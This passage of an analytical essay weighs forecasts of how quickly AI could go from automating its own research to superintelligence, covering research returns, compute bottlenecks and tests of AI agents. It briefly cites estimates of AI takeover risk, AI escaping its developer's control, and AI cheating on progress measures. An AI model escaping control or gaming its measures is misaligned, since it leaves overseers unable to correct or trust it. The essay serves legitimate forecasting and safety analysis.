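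Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. They found about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. The chances of the same amounts happening in four months were about 40% and 10%.

The first result needs very little acceleration. They assume that software and computing power have each supplied half of recent progress, so with fixed chips, three years of overall progress takes six years' worth of software progress. At eight times the old pace, that takes nine months, even if the pace never rises again. Ten years of overall progress takes twenty years' worth of software progress, which would take two and a half years at that eightfold pace. To fit it into one year, research has to keep accelerating, and software has to have room to improve by more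 than ten factors of ten. They consider thirty years of progress in one year very unlikely without a completely new way of building AI.

These figures can give a rough idea of the interval's length, though none of them is a direct estimate of it. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate of what six years of progress might bring, based on the work of AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A company that began with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts would end up with 30 million AIs that think four times faster. Their lead over the top human expert would be about three times that expert's lead over a median one. For AI research, that lead would pass the AI Futures Project's test for superintelligence. Six years of progress in one year falls between the outcome with a 60% chance and the one with a 20% chance. So on this model, an interval of a year or less is a serious possibility but probably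 somewhat less likely than not.

Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation gives a 20% chance of an explosion faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median. Most of the disagreement seems to be about r. One worked example in the April 2025 forecast implies an r of about 4, which is above the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, though the example counts doublings of research speed instead of software quality. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their figures are higher because they give more weight to jumps in the quality of AI's thinking.

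The two models also share some evidence. Both appear to use the same survey of five people to estimate the initial speedup, and Davidson and Houlden also use the other pair's polls on working with less computing power. If those few respondents were wrong, both forecasts would be wrong in the same direction.

Like the AI Futures Project, Davidson and Houlden also assume that development runs at full speed, with no pauses to understand what the AI has done, make sure it's safe or assess the legal risk. The forecasts therefore include no time for checks that hold up the work. If a company stopped for six weeks after each new AI model, those weeks would have to be added to the forecast time.

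### False precision

A more general complaint is that formal models make guesses look more precise than they are. The date "April 2028", for example, depends on the answers of eight friends and on an estimate that ranges from 2.4 to a million years. The AI Futures Project's revisions support the complaint. Between April and December 2025, its median date for fully automated coding moved about three to five years later, and the group said better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

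The modellers don't really dispute this. Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuition, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Davidson and Houlden call theirs a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose exact numbers "are obviously not to be trusted". They still defend modelling because a model sets out its assumptions, so a critic can change one and see how the forecast changes, which is hard to do with a hunch. The AI Futures Project also thinks forecasts from quantitative trends have a better record than intuition alone.

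The defence works in part, because the arithmetic shows which guesses matter, such as whether the speedup keeps rising after the first SAR. But it can't show what the right value is for any of them. "Months to a few years, possibly much longer" is about as much as these models can support, so the specific months named in the forecasts are best ignored.

### The argument from mathematics

In November 2026, two well-known commentators argued for a fast takeoff without a formal model. One was Christiano, who wrote the 2018 essay that is the standard case for a gradual takeoff and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if AI development doesn't slow down. He described superintelligence as AI that is much better than humans at almost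 everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. Patel, in his summary, described it as powerful enough to overthrow the government.

Christiano's argument starts from the automation of AI development. As AI does more of this work, the amount and quality of research labour both rise quickly, according to the passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The rest of the argument is the ordinary software feedback loop. Christiano had changed his view of how soon this loop might start and how strong it might be.

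Mathematics was a large part of the reason. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano argued in a Toronto lecture that AI had brought more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had. He asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He granted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power. But it gets far more money and attention, because automating AI research is a major goal of AI companies.

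Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence by November 2027 depends on both the time until an automated AI researcher arrives and the interval from then to superintelligence. If no automated AI researcher existed in November 2026, reaching superintelligence by November 2027 would require an interval of less than a year. His figure would then imply at least a one-in-three chance of an interval that short. The chance could be much higher, because the interval might also be short if automation comes later.

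He also puts the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10%, and thinks companies should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called a takeover in the next three years, with development at full speed, "something like a coin flip". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that if the recent acceleration in AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

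Patel's own argument helps explain why progress might be fast after automation. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030. He observes that AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and by autumn 2026 it had taken 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

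Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that proving things is only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities, and that they matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want theorems mainly for the understanding they bring, so a machine that works through a long list of conjectures gives them only some of what they want. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and it can use the recipe without understanding why it works. Solving thousands of well-defined problems would therefore be worth far more to the company than to mathematicians.

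His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, since many researchers already saw its central idea, attention, as useful. A tireless AI that knows every neighbouring field might combine existing ideas in this way much sooner. The example is fair, but it's easier to see that the ideas were available once someone has combined them.

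Cindy Wu argued that most of the difficulty lies in defining a measure of progress that an AI can't cheat on. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also described a study he had paid for, which found that better data explained more of the progress in basic language-model training between 2019 and 2026 than better network designs did. The improvements came mainly from filtering data and generating synthetic data. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in other fields, so an AI that can do their job presumably could too.

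This answers part of Wu's objection. How well a model predicts unseen text is a clear measure that is hard to cheat on, but a developer has to train a model to get each score, and an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof without training a model. The success there is therefore good evidence that AI can search through huge numbers of ideas, but much weaker evidence about how quickly it could test them in machine learning.

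Patel's forecast includes both dates and an interval. "By 2030" is a date, and so is his estimate that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. For the interval, he claims that automated research will compress as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one year. Those OpenAI models came out about six years apart, so this is a pace multiplier of roughly 6. At the end of that year, he expects AI to be generally capable in the way people are and on course to surpass them at everything soon afterwards. His essay uses "superintelligence" to mean AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is closer to TED-AI. Superintelligence in the stronger sense would take longer than his one year.

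Under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, making six years of overall progress in one year without new chips would require software to improve twelve times faster than before. That is well within their range but above their median starting speedup of 8, so Patel's one-year scenario probably requires either an accelerating feedback loop or a lot of new chips.

Davidson (2026) had reconsidered that question in *Updates from METR report*, the day before Patel's essay appeared. He considers when the loop will start separately from how strong it will be. New evidence that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic strongly persuaded him that full automation would come sooner. It made him only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating afterwards, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold the loop back. He wrote that it "still could go either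 way". Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster. At that pace, as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6 would take two or three years.

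## The view that it takes many years, or never comes as one event

If full automation makes AI progress only two or three times faster, superintelligence could still be many years away. People who argue against a short interval often combine this claim with two others. One is that AI won't be able to do all of AI research for a long time, which concerns when the interval begins. The other is that AI's abilities may advance quickly while its effects on the world lag far behind, which could be true however long the interval is.

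### A late date for automation

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo debates Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who has long expected slower progress. They differ most over the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at above 50%.

Erdil traces the difference to the strength of the software feedback loop. He doubts that the loop will run through many factors of ten before it fizzles out if chips are fixed and the supply of real-world data is roughly fixed. His example of the result was ten years of progress in six months. He gives this scenario a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence is too thin to support a higher figure.

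Ten years of progress in six months is a pace multiplier of 20, which is extreme even by the standards of people who expect a fast takeoff. Davidson and Houlden's model gives only about a 20% chance of that much progress in a full year, and that is once AI can already replace a company's researchers. Erdil's figure of "20% before 2029" also includes the possibility that AI can't do this by then. Taken literally, it implies that he is no more sceptical than they are about the strength of the loop. He offered the example loosely, so it is weak evidence of his view, but it is far from a confident forecast of a long interval.

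Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to speed up a lot afterwards, though he isn't certain. He also expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing much more data than a person does to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly. But automated researchers can fix such weaknesses quickly only if the loop is strong, which Erdil doubts.

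Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which doesn't give the length of the interval either. His date has also changed. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he said 2045 for an AI able to do everything that people can do remotely. In an earlier conversation published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, he recalled a 2023 dialogue with Cotra and Kokotajlo in which his timelines were about three times as long as Cotra's, and Cotra's about three times as long as Kokotajlo's. He was cautious because AI was improving slowly at acting independently, at common sense and at routine physical tasks. People find these easy, but the abilities behind them may have taken a very long time to evolve, so they could be harder to build than skill at mathematics.

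Erdil now expects that by some point in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the large online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If he is right, much of his earlier argument for a late date will no longer hold.

The two agree on more than Patel expected. Neither thinks their probabilities are hugely different, and both think either figure is high enough that society needs a workable plan. They also agree that antagonising China is a mistake if superintelligence will require a global treaty. They disagree about how well AIs would treat people they vastly outnumber and outthink, and about how much it matters that present AIs mostly seem nice. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

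If the first AI that runs its own research arrived late, governments and developers would have more years beforehand to invent safety checks and try them on weaker systems, but no more time between that AI and superintelligence.

Other forecasters' answers show how loosely dates and intervals are connected. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, gives an AI-written summary of predictions that three AI researchers made on Patel's podcast. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI.)

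| Forecaster | AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive | AI surpasses top experts at all computer-based work |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | about 2 years | 3 to 4 years |
| Beren Millidge | finds 2 years plausible | about 5 years in the areas companies focus on, perhaps longer elsewhere |
| Charlie O'Neill | 5 to 10 years | 5 to 10 years |

O'Neill expects the productivity gain latest of the three but gives the same range for both milestones, so the gap between them could be very short. Schulman's answers are one to two years apart. Neither milestone exactly matches an end of the interval, since researchers who are ten times as productive are still human, and surpassing top experts is closer to TED-AI than to superintelligence. Still, none of the three seems to expect decades between automating research and matching experts at everything else.

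The AI researcher Richard Ngo comes closer to predicting a long interval. In a comment Lambert quotes, Ngo expects no superintelligence within eight years, even without an extensive pause, but thinks AI will advance so fast that the people who predicted it will feel vindicated. If Kokotajlo is right that research will be automated by 2028 and Ngo is right about superintelligence, the interval would last at least six years.

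### What thousands of agents change

Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic run thousands of AI agents at once, and that this speeds up work on important problems with measurable results. But he warns against mistaking this speedup for self-improvement. Using more computing power to run models brings large and fairly predictable gains, and a company can get them without its models becoming any better at making their successors.

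In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, Lambert argued that a runaway loop needs AI to build its own successors, each generation to bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process to stay efficient. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions. He thinks AI will be central to developing AI, but that progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

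Part of the friction comes from managing the agents. A researcher gains a lot from having three or four of them work on different parts of a problem, but few people can get much out of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. The agents are also so similar that extra ones tend to repeat the same ideas. Someone also has to decide which projects get the chips, and Lambert doubts that any company will let AI run experiments from start to finish on billions of dollars' worth of them. He also doubts that companies planning to go public can keep using the same proportion of their chips for research as they acquire more.

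Interconnects also uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Kwa's formula is the special case in which AI does its share instantly. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster instead, the whole job becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Lambert thinks designing and running experiments could soon go ten times faster, but not coming up with hypotheses or building intuition. Suppose each half takes the same amount of a researcher's time. Then research as a whole goes only about 1.8 times faster.

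This is a good argument that automated research will arrive slowly, but a much weaker one about how long superintelligence would take after that. The slow part in the calculation is human thinking, which an automated AI researcher would, by definition, also do. Lambert does say that AI managers will also struggle to find enough useful tasks, and the agents' similarity to one another would remain a problem without people. But a company's reluctance to let AI allocate chips is a choice, and the company could come to see it as a disadvantage if a competitor chose differently.

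He also recalls the excitement about AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022. AutoML never changed his job. He acknowledges that today's agents can do far more, but he expects them to be much better at polishing known methods than at finding new ones. He would change his mind if AI made a fundamental breakthrough that took real imagination. He is highly uncertain whether the companies have already seen such a breakthrough and kept it private.

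The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a stronger claim, because it covers research done by AI without people. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone accelerate. Keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to keep progress from slowing. If that's right, automated researchers could take over the work with little visible effect on the pace of progress. The figure depends on disputed estimates of research returns and of how much computing power limits experiments. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

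Ordinary oversight would work best in the scenario Naam describes. At a pace multiplier of 2, AI would advance during a six-week check only as much as it used to in twelve weeks, and ten years would leave room for more than eighty such checks in a row. Developers could learn from one model's failures before they built the next.

The interval might not have a clear start or end, though. Lambert points out that AI's abilities are very uneven compared with a person's, so it won't become a "remote worker" or an "AI researcher" on a particular day. It will take over most of a job while a long tail of tasks remains. A rule that required stricter checks once AI could do all of AI research might never take effect, even if AI did 95% of the work. Regular checks, or checks triggered by specific abilities, would avoid this problem.

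### Checkable and open-ended research

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the usual evidence for self-improvement covers the wrong tasks. Most tests use tasks whose success is easy to verify, such as making a program run faster. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones, where part of the job is to work out what counts as success.

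Their most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The experiment used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that the data in a table has drifted away from what a model can handle. Two agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each got one question, six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and rented processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results on a six-point scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

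The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken systems and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Their first hypotheses resembled the original authors' own. Their problems began when they tested those hypotheses on small, artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried and rejected six approaches in fourteen hours. With 110 hours left, it then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked to design couldn't exist. AI reviewers criticised draft after draft, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

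Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Several members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. But the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic restricts what the model can do in frontier AI research, and developers have since released better models.

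More recent tests suggest that newer models haven't closed the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it can't yet, based on early evidence from a new test called InnovationEval.

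These results are strong evidence that automated AI researchers didn't exist when the tests took place. They are weaker evidence about what happens once such researchers exist, because an AI that can choose its own research questions must already have crossed the chasm. AI might also cross it quickly. The AI reviewers in the two-paper experiment noticed many of the faults that the human experts did, so a company might use such reviewers to train better AI researchers. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper. A test that included some good papers would help to settle this.

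### Which objections survive Patel's replies

Patel answers this argument by saying that AI may not need to be good at open-ended research. One of his readers, Jim, wrote that he used AI every day in a real job and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel conceded much of this, saying that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that a system that can solve a Millennium Prize problem can't edit his videos. But he argued that AI only has to become good at AI research, which can then produce AI that is good at the rest.

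That reply answers Jim's objection, because experience of ordinary office work is weak evidence of how fast AI can improve training methods. The objection is still evidence that AI is slow to change most jobs, but that is a different claim.

Wu makes a stronger objection, that the hard part is defining a measure AI can't cheat on. Patel listed measures and also argued that gains on narrow tasks spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images. Developers first got reasoning models working on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the same methods now help in many other fields. So AI could pursue a narrow target and still make broad progress.

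But these examples are famous because they spread, and people forget the many ideas that helped with only one test. Interconnects notes a long-standing gap between which models score better and which ones people find more useful, and argues that the best researchers are good at making many ideas work together, which is much harder than improving a single score. The agents in the two-paper experiment also made bad decisions where no score applied, such as whether to give up after a disappointing result from a tiny dataset. Companies have good measures of a finished model, but they don't yet have an automatic way to tell whether a line of research is worth continuing.

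This matters more if more of AI development is open-ended, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much is. If steady improvement on measurable targets is enough to advance AI, Patel could be right about fast progress even though AI remains a poor scientist in other ways.

### Fast capability, slow effects

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they mainly argue that people and organisations will take much longer to change, and that this will set the pace at which AI transforms society. They sort opinions by whether someone takes AI's potential seriously, and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a new ability and its effects. Many AI company leaders, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, see the potential but neglect the obstacles. People who want to protect existing professions and procedures do the reverse. The "missing quadrant" of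 the title refers to those who take both seriously.

They give medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also ask whether computer simulations or reformed regulators could make testing faster.

The idea goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute in which Narayanan and Kapoor counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

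Even if AI reaches superintelligence quickly, its effects could come slowly. A company could go from an automated AI researcher to superintelligence in six months while hospitals were still deciding whether to buy the previous year's model. But the most dangerous effects may not be delayed in this way, since an AI wouldn't need a regulator's approval to break into computer systems or escape its developer's control. Mowshowitz distinguishes between when AI gains an ability, when it affects the physical world, and when people can no longer change the outcome. That last point could come before most people had noticed much difference in their daily lives.

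This view leads to a different kind of oversight. Kapoor and colleagues expect many people to have access to highly capable models, so they don't want safety to depend mainly on making each model behave well or keeping it out of the wrong hands. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence. Many of the important checks would then happen where AI is used, for instance when a hospital lets it prescribe drugs or a bank lets it move money.

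Checks on deployment don't depend on guessing how long the interval will be. But they can't cover a model that its developer uses only internally to build the next one, and the software feedback loop would run inside the developer. Mowshowitz, who thinks a SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback if things take longer. Checks on deployment could be part of the fallback, but a developer's internal models would need their own checks from the start.

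## Whether research returns and computing power hold the loop back

Whether the software feedback loop speeds up or slows down depends mainly on r, the returns to research. The chips needed for experiments and the time needed to train a new model could also hold the loop back. AI companies have data on this but publish very little, so outsiders work from staff numbers, chip prices and old test results.

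### Estimates of r

Dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research input gives an estimate of r. In Forethought's March 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson do this for computer algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year over several decades, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, so r is 4. They put little weight on this estimate, and most of those programmers were presumably not inventing algorithms.

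Researchers at Epoch AI measure progress in particular fields by how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, and compare that progress with growth in the number of researchers. In image recognition, the computing power needed has halved about every nine months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several of their results and adds an estimate for the efficiency of running AI models, as opposed to training them.

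| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Three of the four ranges include 1, and the fourth, for language models, starts just above it. Epoch's central estimates for some other fields run from 1.1 for linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

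Eth and Davidson adjust the AI figures before using them. They raise the figures by up to a factor of 2 because improvements made after training and faster ways of running a model multiply the gains from better training, and by up to another factor of 2 for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. This gives a range for r of about 1 to 4, which they halve to 0.5 to 2 because past progress happened while the supply of chips was growing. Each adjustment is a judgement, and any one of them could move r across the threshold.

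The data for both parts of the ratio are poor. Tadepalli's 1.07 comes from dividing 0.92, the yearly growth in efficiency, by 0.86, the yearly growth in staff at leading AI companies. (These are logarithmic rates, in which a doubling is 0.69.) But the 0.92 is an average of four estimates that run from 0.09 to 1.17, and the lowest would make r about 0.1. The result also depends on which staff are counted. Research and engineering staff across the whole industry grew by only about 23% a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.21, and dividing by that gives an r of about 4.4. Neither count is right. The leading companies' staff are too narrow a measure because those companies also use ideas from universities and other fields, and the count includes people who do no research.

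Tadepalli also objects that most models treat better AI as simply more AI. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does per chip. If AI only does more work per chip, the tasks that still need people hold up the rest. If it only learns new tasks, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more of them. Progress keeps accelerating only when both improve fast enough, which happened in 49% of the simulations.

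Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't a probability. The figure also describes a world where people still do some of the research, whereas the interval starts once AI can do all of it. From then on, the efficiency condition is more relevant, and it held in 56% of the simulations. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and the possibility that AI develops better research taste than any human.

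Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, get a return of almost exactly 1, because in their figures both efficiency and research input tripled each year. They also ask whether the loop was already sustaining itself. In Epoch's index of AI capabilities, multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. To sustain the loop, those 6.5 points must also multiply research effort by 2.7, or about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Even if AI had made the company's engineers four times as productive over those 16 points, as a staff survey suggested, the gain would be only 9% per point.

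By this estimate, the loop was too weak to sustain itself, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They also expect the gain per point to keep rising, as it has recently. Their calculation covers people working with AI tools, and an AI that could replace those people might add much more per point.

### When research needs chips as well as ideas

More research labour helps less if every idea needs an experiment and there are only so many chips to run experiments on. Economists describe this kind of dependence with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

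Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is research labour. All three start at 1. The parameter ρ sets how well labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. At ρ = 1, K and L are perfect substitutes, and Y is their average. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, they become perfect complements, like left and right shoes, and Y approaches the smaller of the two.

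At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. Extra labour then always helps, though less and less. When ρ is below zero and K stays at 1, Y can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ), because the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. The table shows the pace of progress for different amounts of labour on the same chips, along with the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

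| ρ | σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 1.50 | 51 | 5,000 | no ceiling |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

An essay from Epoch AI used a value of about −0.4, which comes from American manufacturing. If that value holds for AI research, no number of automated researchers could make software progress even six times faster than before. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, so progress would then slow again.

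Davidson answers this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, but they often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. In a software explosion, that ratio would change by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. They tend to be closer to zero over longer periods, possibly because firms find ways of working that suit whatever they have most of. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in this way within days or weeks.

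Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone makes training at least 100,000 times more effective within a year. His point about extrapolation is good, but it applies to every value of ρ, so data from factories can't establish that AI research has a high ceiling any more than a low one. He favors the higher values mostly from thinking, and asking AI researchers, about what unlimited talent could achieve with today's chips.

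### What AI companies buy

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. Their data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If companies buy far more computing power per researcher when researchers become more expensive relative to computing power, the two are probably good substitutes. By this method, σ is 2.58, high enough that a shortage of chips wouldn't stop the loop.

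They then tried a version in which research needs experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs. Progress in this version depends on how many such experiments the company can run, which depends on its research computing power divided by the computing power that goes into training. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are perfect complements.

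The answers differ because the two prices, measured relative to the cost of a researcher, moved in opposite directions. Computing power became much cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could do some of the researchers' work. But training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Spending a growing share on something as it gets more expensive suggests that the companies couldn't do without it.

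If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates as long as r is above 1. If σ is below 1, it accelerates only if a fixed team of human researchers could make faster and faster progress forever, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They had no direct data on research computing power. Based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that it was always a third of training computing power, in every company and every year. In the version with large experiments, this puts training computing power on both sides of the regression, which partly explains the almost perfect fit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. The error would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside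 the companies knows whether it did.

The result of 2.58 is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing power, it fell to 0.89, just inside the range for complements. They present their findings cautiously, and Cunningham's group, which includes both of them, calls them inconclusive. The study does establish that the answer depends heavily on whether AI research needs experiments close to frontier size.

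### Smaller, cheaper and better-chosen experiments

Davidson thinks computing power may not hold the loop back. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, and automated researchers might learn to predict from similarly small experiments how most new ideas would work at full scale. He also points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run has fallen over the past ten years. If research depended on such experiments, he argues, algorithms should have improved more slowly.

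*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation for why they didn't. An earlier estimate was that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known innovations from a small language model and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of 10, and they estimate that others reduced it by less than another factor of 10.

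Most of the remaining gain came from innovations that help more as models get bigger. The transformer, for example, was 7.9 times as efficient as the design it replaced at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolated to the scale of the largest models of 2017, its advantage is about 77-fold. Gundlach and colleagues can explain a total gain of about 3,400-fold by 2023. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for all but a factor of about 2.6.

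This weakens Davidson's historical argument, since algorithms may have seemed to improve steadily only because training runs kept growing. With a fixed stock of chips, that source of progress would end. It also suggests r could be much lower on fixed chips than the historical figures imply.

But the same study also suggests that small experiments can be useful. Its largest transformer had just 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), yet the team could see the transformer pulling ahead as size increased. Researchers can sometimes tell that an idea will matter at a large size by testing it at several small ones. They can also be misled, as happened with a widely cited 2020 rule for balancing model size against training data. The rule was mistaken, partly because it was based on models that were too small, and it was not corrected until 2022.

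Another possibility, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, is that AI researchers found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of the chips they had. Academic groups with small budgets already do this to some extent, though nobody knows how much could be gained this way.

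Another reply is that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. To estimate roughly how much this helps, suppose software efficiency triples each year, staff grow 2.3-fold, spending on computing power grows 3.7-fold, and computing power accounts for two thirds of research spending. These figures are all within the published estimates.

With only staff as the input, r is 1.3. Counting computing power as well lowers it to 0.96. If chips then stop growing and ρ is 0, AI can expand only labour, which is a third of the input, and the effective return falls to 0.32. If experiments need less computing power as software improves, the return rises again, but only to 0.58. The recovery is only partial because experiments were also becoming more efficient in the past, so past progress took more input than the chip numbers alone indicate.

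Experiments that need less computing power therefore nearly double the return, but it stays below 1. Even if software efficiency had been growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list, the return would be only 0.86. This calculation leaves out any improvement in the researchers themselves. The return could still exceed 1 if AI became much better at choosing experiments than the people it replaced.

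So far there is little sign of that when companies simply spend more on agents. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. An automated AI researcher would by definition do better than these agents, but the test shows that a lot of cheap labour can quickly run out of good ideas.

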